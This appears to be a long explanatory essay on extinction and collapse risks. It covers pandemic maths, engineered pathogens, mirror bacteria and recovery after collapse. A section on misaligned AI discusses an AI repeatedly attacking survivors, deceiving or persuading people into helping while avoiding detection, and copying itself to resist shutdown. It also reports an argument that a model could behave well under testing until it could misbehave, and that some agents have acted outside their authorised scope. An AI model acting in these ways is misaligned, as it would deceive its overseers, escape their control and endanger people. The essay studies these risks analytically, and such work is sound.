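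The time it takes to restart a damaged grid is just as important, and a simulation can't measure it well. NERC's large exercise in November 2025 drew over 370 organisations but produced no estimate of recovery time, according to Walter. A utility could isolate a small part of its network, remove a tenth of the relays at random and time how long its crews took to restore power using only the spares and fuel they had. If they needed weeks because they ran out of relays, buying more would be a cheap way to save many lives.

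## Whether a pandemic could kill nearly everyone

Unlike an electromagnetic pulse, which mainly damages machines, a pandemic leaves power stations intact but sickens the people who run them. To kill nearly everyone, a disease would have to infect almost the whole world and kill almost everyone it infected. Some natural diseases have spread nearly everywhere, and a few kill nearly every patient, but none has done both.

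### The share of people who catch a disease

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. An outbreak dies out if R0 is below 1, but if R0 is above 1 it grows until so many people have had the disease that each new case infects, on average, fewer than one other person.

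By the end, a share *z* of the population has caught the disease, and *z* satisfies the final-size relation:

*z* = 1 − exp(−R0·*z*)

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the share of a population that escapes infection from the number of transmissions. If *z* × *N* people out of *N* catch the disease and each passes it on R0 times, there are R0·*z*·*N* transmissions, or an average of R0·*z* per person, including some to people who have already had it. If the transmissions fall at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−R0·*z*). People who receive none escape infection, so this chance equals their share of the population, 1 − *z*.

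To solve the equation, start with a guess of 1 and keep feeding the answer back in. For an R0 of 2, this gives 0.865, then 0.823, then 0.807, and eventually settles at 0.797. For an R0 of 5, it settles at 0.993. Multiplying by 8.2 billion people and by the fatality rate (the share of infected people who die) gives the number of deaths:

| Fatality rate | Dead if R0 is 2 | Dead if R0 is 5 |
|---|---|---|
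| 1% | 65 million (0.8% of humanity) | 81 million (1%) |
| 10% | 650 million (8%) | 810 million (9.9%) |
| 50% | 3.3 billion (40%) | 4.1 billion (50%) |
| 90% | 5.9 billion (72%) | 7.3 billion (89%) |
| 100% | 6.5 billion (80%) | 8.1 billion (99.3%) |

A disease with an R0 of 2 would need a fatality rate of about 12.5% to kill a tenth of humanity in one wave. Before vaccines, COVID-19 killed about 0.5% to 1% of the people it infected.

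Even if every infected person died, an R0 of 5 would leave 57 million people uninfected. For fewer than 5,000 to escape infection, R0 would have to be above ln(8.2 billion ÷ 5,000), or about 14. Measles is that contagious, with an R0 usually estimated at 12 to 18, but most people survive it. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but it almost never spreads from person to person.

### What the formula leaves out

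The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else, but a herder in Mongolia is very unlikely to infect a commuter in Tokyo. Researchers can add households, workplaces and distance to the model, as in *The impact of spatial and social structure on an SIR epidemic*. The disease cannot reach a village with no visitors, however high R0 is. The formula's prediction that only a few thousand people would escape a measles-like disease is therefore least reliable for isolated people, whose survival matters most to whether humanity goes extinct.

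It also assumes that people behave normally while their neighbours die. If they cut their contacts so that each case infects 1.5 people instead of 5, the share who catch the disease falls from 99.3% to 58%. If each case infects fewer than one, the outbreak shrinks. Some of these gains can disappear if people go back to normal too early, but others would last. With an R0 of 5, cases start to fall once 80% of people are immune. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* derives the general formula for this threshold, 1 − 1/R0. An uncontrolled epidemic overshoots the threshold because so many people are still infectious when it reaches that point. A slower one could stop close to 80%, leaving 1.6 billion people uninfected instead of 57 million.

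People also differ in how vulnerable they are. About 1% of people of northern European descent have two copies of a gene variant that protects them almost completely against most strains of HIV. If one person in 10,000 had similar protection against a new disease, 820,000 people would survive it even if it reached everyone.

Evolution can make a disease less deadly, though it doesn't always. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, and the first strain killed over 99% of those it infected. Rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus, so milder strains spread better. Within a few years most strains killed 70% to 95%, and the surviving rabbits' offspring were more resistant. But when a disease spreads mainly before its victims become seriously ill, milder strains have little advantage.

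Some of the omissions make the formula too optimistic. Immunity can fade, a new strain can infect people who recovered from the old one, and the fatality rate rises when hospitals are full or nobody is left to bring patients water.

### What past pandemics did

| Epidemic | Population at risk | Share that died |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–53 | Europe | 25% to 50% |
| Epidemics after 1492, to about 1600 | Indigenous Americans | About 90%, from all causes |
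| Influenza, 1918–20 | World | 1% to 5% |
| COVID-19, 2020–23 | World | 0.2% to 0.4% |

The Americas had by far the worst losses. In 2019 Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated that about 60 million people lived there in 1492 and only about 6 million a century later. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases arrived one after another among people who had no immunity. Europeans were also killing, enslaving and displacing the survivors, who then had less food and less chance to recover between epidemics. No single disease killed 90% of the population, and millions of people survived all of them. But the Aztec and Inca states fell, so this is the best historical evidence that disease can help to end a civilisation, at least when an invader takes advantage.

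Some places have kept a pandemic out. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its harbour, and nobody there died of influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship from Auckland land its sick passengers and lost about 22% of its people. The Pacific nation of Tuvalu had no community spread of COVID-19 until late 2022, when most of its adults had already been vaccinated.

Isolation protects people only while it lasts, though. Iceland escaped the Black Death, but plague reached it in 1402 and killed perhaps half the population. In 1918 a supply ship brought influenza to Okak, a remote settlement in Labrador, where it killed 204 of the 263 people. So many fell ill at once that hardly anyone could fetch wood or feed the children. To survive a worldwide pandemic, a remote group would have to stay isolated until the disease died out elsewhere or someone produced a vaccine.

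A disease that infects only people and gives lasting immunity would eventually run out of people to infect in a small population. Measles, for example, persists only in connected populations of at least several hundred thousand, because smaller ones don't have enough births to keep it going. A pandemic that killed most of humanity and disrupted travel could leave the survivors in groups too small to sustain it.

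### Animals that disease wiped out

Disease has wiped out animal species, but rarely by itself. In 2006 Katherine Smith and colleagues found that disease had contributed to fewer than 4% of the 833 plant and animal extinctions known since 1500. One of the clearest cases is on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, where two native species of rat died out within about a decade of black rats arriving by ship around 1900. The black rats carried a blood parasite, and researchers have since found its DNA in museum specimens of one of the native species.

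The most destructive known wildlife disease is caused by a fungus that infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the fungus had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species and the presumed extinction of 90. Other scientists objected a year later that they couldn't reproduce the analysis and that many of the cases lacked direct evidence. Still, few doubt that the fungus has wiped out some species.

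Those rats lived on one island, and many of the lost frogs lived on a few mountainsides. People live on every continent and can recognise an epidemic, close a road or boil water. The fungus also lives on frogs that tolerate it, so it can keep infecting a vulnerable species when only a handful are left. A disease that spreads only between people has no other host to survive in. A human disease that also lived in birds or soil would be much more dangerous to isolated groups, because it could reach them without a human visitor.

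### When essential workers stay at home

A pandemic could cause a collapse with far fewer deaths than extinction would require. Suppose a water works has ten trained operators and needs at least six to keep running. If each independently has a 90% chance of coming to work, the works will almost certainly have enough. The table shows how that chance changes if more operators are absent because they are sick, dead, caring for relatives or afraid, and if a city also needs a power station and a fuel depot with the same staffing.

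| Chance that each worker comes in | One service has enough staff | All three have enough |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| 70% | 85% | 61% |
| 50% | 38% | 5% |

Fear could therefore matter more than the death toll. When Ran Balicer and colleagues surveyed public health workers in Maryland in 2005, nearly half said they would probably not report for duty in an influenza pandemic. Most essential workers kept going to work during COVID-19, but they faced a much smaller risk of death than they would in a pandemic that killed a third of the people who caught it.

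The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 was closer to that. It killed about 11,300 people, including hundreds of health workers. Patients stayed away from clinics, and many clinics closed. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues estimated that if access to care halved, about 10,600 more people would die of malaria, HIV and tuberculosis. The three worst-hit states survived, but they had a lot of foreign help, which wouldn't be available if every country had the same emergency.

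A failure like this should be easier to reverse than damage from an EMP or a nuclear war, because the equipment still works. If a disease kills 10% of the people it infects, the other 90% recover and many can return to work with some immunity. But a city can't go months without clean water. Collapse becomes much more plausible if the disease kills most of the people who know how to run the equipment, or if new waves of infection keep them at home.

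This is why Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author of the "wildfire" scenario described earlier, wants governments to give essential workers protective equipment that they trust. A good reusable respirator costs roughly 40 dollars, so 50 million would cost about 2 billion dollars. The workers would also need spare filters, practice with the respirators and some assurance that their families were safe.

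### Engineered pathogens

The main reason to think that the historical record understates the danger is that someone could try to engineer a pathogen to kill as many people as possible. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and any deaths they cause are a by-product. An attacker might produce a combination of traits that evolution would be unlikely to favour. People might have no immunity to the result, and existing vaccines might not work. An attacker could also try again after a failure.

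Esvelt worries that this ability will spread. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, his 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, he argued that thousands of people could soon be able to release new pandemics. He recommended restricting dangerous knowledge and materials, monitoring widely enough to notice an unknown pathogen early, and providing defences that work against any pathogen, such as respirators and cleaner indoor air. His argument is mostly about how many people could cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't show that any of them could cause extinction.

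Critics think he underestimates how hard the work is. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet and American weapons programmes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argues that success depends on hands-on skill and well-run teams, which written instructions can't replace. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people over decades and still had many failures. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the 1990s killed nobody. This is good evidence about small groups in the past, but it is less reassuring about governments or a future in which machines do more of the skilled work.

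Isolated groups would remain the chief obstacle to extinction, whoever made such a pathogen. About a thousand people spend each winter in Antarctica, and many Indigenous groups in the Amazon and New Guinea avoid outsiders. Other communities would close their borders as soon as they heard of the outbreak. Even a pathogen that spread unnoticed at first would have to reach nearly all of these places and leave almost no survivors in each. Nobody could know in advance that it would, since laboratory work can't show how a new disease would behave in billions of people. This is the best argument for treating extinction from an engineered pathogen as much less likely than a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity.

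### The trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Recent AI systems do well on written biology tests, so researchers have asked whether they could give beginners the hands-on skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that modelled part of making a virus in a laboratory.

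Access to AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became somewhat less confident in its usefulness, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

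So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

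The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't show that AI gives no help, what newer models would do, or how much they would help someone who already had training. Participants also had it easier than an attacker would in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to join the tasks into a single project.

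### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, a threat that isolation might not protect against. Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once.

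Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that mirror bacteria could escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that alert the immune system and didn't reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the body normally clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They wouldn't need toxins or any special adaptation to people, according to *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to the subject for microbiologists.

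Outdoors, viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species through soil, water and animals. Adamala and colleagues say they can't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Unlike a disease that passes between people, mirror bacteria could persist without any particular host, as the frog fungus does, so people on a remote island might catch them from the soil or a migrating bird. The bacteria could also kill their crops and livestock. A single organism would then threaten nearly every group of survivors, much like the common cause in the earlier model.

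According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), only a few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, and protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. People in sealed buildings with filtered air and indoor crops might survive, but few such places exist.

Several steps in this argument are uncertain. Mirror bacteria might not find enough usable food, since many nutrients also have a handedness, or immune systems might cope better than the experiments suggest. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* acknowledges that the threat could prove much smaller than people fear, or that mirror life could be impossible. Scientists can test how immune systems react to single mirror molecules, but not how a whole organism would spread. Notes from a British expert meeting, quoted in *Circularly polarized luminescence as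 a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, state, "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being."

The warning deserves weight partly because some of the 38 had wanted to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. The benefits look small in comparison, because chemists can already make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living cell. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, weighed the risks and benefits separately and also concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but mirror organisms currently are not.

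Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Two of the original 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the group's recommendations that September. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed an international forum to agree on red lines.

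Opinion is more divided on a ban. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a poll of 125 people at a meeting on biosafety and policy. Only 27% wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation. One worry is that a careless rule would also stop useful work, so the experts convened by the UK's Government Office for Science (2025) asked for a clear line between single mirror molecules and anything that can reproduce.

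Governments have been slower, and as of July 2026 had not set out any policy responses, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). They probably have some time, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts the technology perhaps 10 to 30 years away. But a ban on building mirror organisms would be easiest to pass now, while no laboratory is known to be trying to build them and no company would lose a product.

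## Whether a misaligned AI could eliminate the survivors

If a virus died out before reaching an Antarctic base, the people there would be safe from it. A misaligned AI could keep searching for them, watch how they defended themselves and change its approach.

### An attacker that can try again

In the earlier model of 500 separated groups, each group faced a single catastrophe. Suppose instead that an AI attacks repeatedly, and that each group has an even chance of surviving each round. The chance that no group is left after *n* rounds is:

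(1 − 0.5^*n*)^500

| Rounds | Groups left, on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | practically zero |
| 5 | 16 | practically zero |
| 10 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 15 | 0.02 | 98% |

Even an attacker that misses half its targets in each round will probably get them all if it can keep going. But the model assumes that the survivors never get better at hiding and that the AI never breaks down. If the AI had a 20% chance in each round of permanently losing its power supply or hardware, its chance of lasting ten rounds would be only 11% (0.8^10). The survivors' chances therefore depend heavily on how long the AI could keep running once most of the people who maintain its machines were dead.

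### RAND's three cases

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count a collapse of society as extinction, and they assumed that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

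| Case | Verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Pathogens | Possible, likelihood unknown | Isolated communities |
| Heat-trapping gases | A true extinction threat | Producing enough without being stopped |

The conclusion about nuclear war accounts for nuclear winter as well as blast and fallout. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even the worst choice of targets would darken the sky less than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did.

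The team was less sure about pathogens. It couldn't determine whether extinction was likely but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

Heat-trapping gases came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles, but the team called the more potent gases described earlier "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It also admitted that it was unclear how an AI would help cause such heating.

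Judging each case separately may understate the danger. The Sociable reports that the team expected a determined attacker to combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
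- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The attempt would fail if the AI lacked even one of the four. Vermeer nevertheless thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

The four requirements may not be independent, which would make them a weaker safeguard. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being met by some date. If they were independent, the chance of all four being met would be 0.2^4, or 1 in 625. But a system that could design and run factories would probably also be good at controlling machines and persuading people. If a single breakthrough met all four requirements, the chance would be close to 20%.

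The first requirement is also debatable. RAND's claim that extinction requires intent is convincing for the three cases it studied, but it doesn't cover the possibility, raised in the forecasting tournament, that an AI might cause extinction without intending to, by using up the resources people need.

Vermeer doesn't think his findings justify halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most potent gases, improve pandemic surveillance and fund AI safety research. These measures would also help against less extreme harms.

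### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, thinks RAND was far too confident that killing everyone would be hard. It objects first that the study gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. In effect, three people tried to guess the plans of something much smarter than themselves, much as a military planner in 1900 might have tried to list every way to destroy a city and left out nuclear weapons.

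Some readers replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should name at least one that RAND had missed. This is a reasonable request, since a plan has to be described before anyone can test it. But the optimistic conclusion still doesn't follow, because a study of three known threats can show that extinction is possible but can't rule it out.

The Observatory's other objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.013% of the country's 9 million people. An AI that gained control of the world in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

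Defenders of RAND say this criticism changes the question, because the team deliberately studied extinction and not loss of control. The Dutch comparison also omits that the German army already held much of the country when Rotterdam burned, and that Germany then relied on Dutch officials, police and railway workers to run it. The occupation ended after five years, but it ended because armies came from outside, and no outside army could free people from an AI that controlled the whole world.

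This second objection weakens RAND's argument more than the first, because it changes when an AI would need to manage without people. In RAND's cases, the AI must manage without them as soon as society starts to collapse. An AI that was already in control could keep people alive for decades while they built the machines that would replace them. But it would have to hold on to power all that time, and people would have decades to notice and fight back.

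### Yudkowsky, Soares and the sceptics

RAND didn't examine why an AI would turn against people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to explain this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at nearly every kind of thinking.

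Their argument starts with how engineers make these systems. According to Lawfare's review, they consider AI "grown, not crafted". Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody writes its goals into it or can reliably read them off the numbers afterwards.

Next, they argue that a system can end up with different goals from the ones its training rewarded, and they compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and one result was a desire for sex. People then invented contraception, which satisfies the desire without producing descendants.

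An AI with strange goals could threaten people without hating them. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and harder if people might switch the system off. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a conflict, which they think the AI would win easily.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, calls the book a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises, with a definition of intelligence that assumes the conclusion. The complaint about the definition has some force, because if intelligence means the ability to achieve any goal, a superintelligence wins every conflict by definition. Real problems often need more than thought. A brilliant engineer still has to wait for concrete to set and experiments to finish, and can't build anything if nobody delivers the parts.

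Sceptics can also accept that training produces imperfect goals but doubt that the errors would be deadly. Today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers test them and retrain them when they misbehave. A flawed AI might just be lazy or too eager to please. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system smart enough to recognise a test could behave well until it could safely misbehave, and that people wouldn't get a second try.

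An older essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, makes the more practical objection that if everyone suddenly died, the AI would probably be doomed too, because people run the power stations that supply its electricity. This is a strong argument against a surprise attack by anything like a current system. It is weaker against an AI that understood the problem, which would wait until it had replacements for those workers.

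There is good support for the claim that developers can't fully specify or inspect an AI's goals, but much less for the claim that a superintelligence would easily win, because nobody has ever observed one. The book's conclusion depends on both claims, so near-certainty that everyone would die isn't justified. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

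### What AI systems can do in 2026

No public evidence shows that any AI system has the goal of causing human extinction. Axios reports that experts generally agree on this, and that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. AI agents have recently acted outside their authorised scope, which suggests that developers' control is unreliable but not that any system has the goal of killing people.

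The evidence is strongest for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Five of the eight researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the first experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

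The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than ordinary people. The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

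Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were bad at spotting the false ones.

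When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a persuasive AI still has to reach people and hold their attention, which is harder when they aren't paid to take part.

Changing a stranger's view of a policy is much easier than persuading someone to help cause a catastrophe. An AI could instead deceive people about the purpose of their work, but it would then have to keep that purpose secret. Suppose a plan needs 100 people, each with a 1% chance per year of discovering its purpose and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.99^100, or 37%, in the first year, and 0.99^500, or 0.7%, over five years. A slow plan that depended on many people would therefore probably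 leak, though a warning helps only if someone acts on it.

The AI Security Institute has also tested whether models can copy themselves onto other computers, which would make them harder to switch off. Success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These were simplified tasks in a controlled setting, so they don't show that a model could do the same against companies trying to stop it. An AI with many copies would still depend on people for electricity.

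Control over physical systems is harder to assess. Computers already run much of the equipment in power stations, waterworks and factories. An AI that took over those computers could do great harm, for example by attacking a power grid, but breaking a machine takes much less skill than keeping it working.

### Running industry without people

To outlive humanity, an AI would eventually need what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficiency. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she describes AI systems that have their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots and need no physical or mental work from people. If a plague killed everyone, these systems could repair themselves, keep their power stations running and continue expanding.

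Nobody has demonstrated anything close to this. The Japanese company Fanuc has reportedly let robots build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision, but people deliver the materials and fix what breaks. The world has nearly 5 million industrial robots, but most are fixed in place and do one narrow job. Making advanced chips is even harder, because it depends on the Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines mentioned earlier, and on thousands of suppliers of chemicals, lenses and spare parts.

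However, an AI might not need all this at once. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year and it couldn't make new ones, 35% would still work after 10 years and 12% after 20. Solar panels can last 25 years or more. A small system with a few capable robots might survive by scavenging parts from abandoned data centres while it learned to make its own.

The AI would be much weaker in the meantime. Its scavenging robots would have to replace batteries, repair cables and clear storm damage, which would leave fewer to search mountains and islands for people. The survivors would need only food and water, which they already know how to get, and could attack the AI's solar panels. An AI that killed most of humanity too early could therefore leave both sides struggling to survive.

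Robotics companies could safely help answer this question by running a solar farm and a small data centre for a year with no people on site, no remote human help and no deliveries, and recording everything that broke. If robots handled nearly all the repairs, one of the best reasons to expect survivors would be much weaker. If the site failed within weeks, a surprise attack would look like a very poor plan for any AI that needed to keep running.

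### Losing control without mass death

People could also lose control of civilisation without an attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improved steadily and there was no secret plan. This route requires neither the objective of extinction nor the ability to hide from people, which are two of RAND's four capabilities.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people can strike, vote, quit or refuse orders. If AI did all this work more cheaply, people would lose much of that leverage. Companies and countries that insisted on keeping humans in charge would lose out to competitors that didn't.

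Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages, which is about labour's share in the United States. AI then raises production to 1,000 units, but only 3% goes to wages. Workers now earn 30 units instead of 60. If the government taxes AI companies and hands out another 90, people have 120 units, twice their old wages, but only 12% of what the economy produces.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but most of the economy no longer responds to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs. This could happen in the example if the government stopped the payments, or if AI companies bid up land and energy prices until 120 units no longer bought enough food.

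Whether the payments continued would depend on the government, which might have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that get most of their revenue from oil, which don't need to tax their citizens much and so can more easily ignore them. An oil state still needs people to staff its police and army. A government with automated security forces wouldn't have to worry that its soldiers might side with protesters.

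Culture could change too, if people came to rely on AI for news, advice and friendship. Harmful ideologies have always needed enough living followers to spread them, which limits the damage they can do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even if it ruined the people who believed it.

Each change could make the others harder to resist. Companies that profited from AI could spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If people asked the state to protect them from the companies, they would become more dependent on the state. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

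Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their money and influence, and that this might end in extinction because they couldn't then secure the land and energy they need to live. One of them told Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre that surveys experts, that it could be more likely than not that humanity will be completely disempowered and go extinct, whether quickly or gradually.

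Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out most of what people do when they feel threatened. He says it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down. He thinks a society that slid into powerlessness without serious opposition would be very unusual. He expects movements for and against AI, and differences between countries, to change the course of the process in ways nobody can predict by extrapolating current trends.

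People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička thinks fear of powerful AI could similarly cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology itself did.

He is probably right that people wouldn't give up control quietly. But resistance doesn't always work, and conflict could speed up the loss of control, for example if rival armies handed more decisions to AI so as not to fall behind. Scientists stopped research on mirror bacteria partly because no company was making money from them. A government that restricted AI would face opposition from companies that make money from it, and would worry about rivals that didn't restrict it.

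A world like this would still have farms, ports and power stations, so civilisation wouldn't have collapsed as it might after a nuclear war. All 8.2 billion people might be alive, at least at first. But if they could no longer decide what the farms grew or who received the electricity, humans would no longer run civilisation.

This would be easier to reverse early. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. Governments could also ensure that enough people can still run the grid, the courts and the food supply without AI, and have them practise regularly.

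## Whether survivors would rebuild

A catastrophe that left hundreds of millions of people alive could still end civilisation if the survivors never rebuilt it. They might die out within a few decades, or live as farmers or foragers until a later disaster killed them. People who can farm or run a power station without outside help would therefore be valuable after any of these catastrophes.

Luisa Rodriguez made the most detailed attempt to determine whether survivors would rebuild, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* She imagined three catastrophes and asked whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. The work is rough, as she acknowledges, and she spent only an hour or two on some of the main questions, including violence.

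### Rodriguez's three cases

| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Example | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Moderate pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Nuclear war | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | War with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

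Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere if half of humanity died and the machinery still worked, but she considers what would happen if it did. She estimates that leftover food and other goods would support billions of people for several months to a year. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview with her, gives a much shorter figure of a week or two for grain. Her longer estimate looks more accurate. Four billion people eating 2,100 calories a day would need about 880 million tonnes of cereals a year, and the world stores roughly 900 million tonnes, though about half of that is in China.

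She expects armed groups to fight over the stocks until only 10 to 100 million people are left, when they would gain more from farming than from fighting. On that estimate, if the mildest of her catastrophes led to collapse, more than 97% of its initial survivors would later die. There is little evidence on how violent survivors would be. Sociologists have found that people mostly co-operate after earthquakes and hurricanes, but those people could expect help to arrive.

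Between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez assumes that at least a tenth of them could carry on. Others could learn to feed themselves while stocks last, a time she calls the grace period, but people don't always manage this. The hundred or so men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for centuries, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook covers nearly all the techniques such explorers lacked, but hungry beginners might not be able to learn them from a book.

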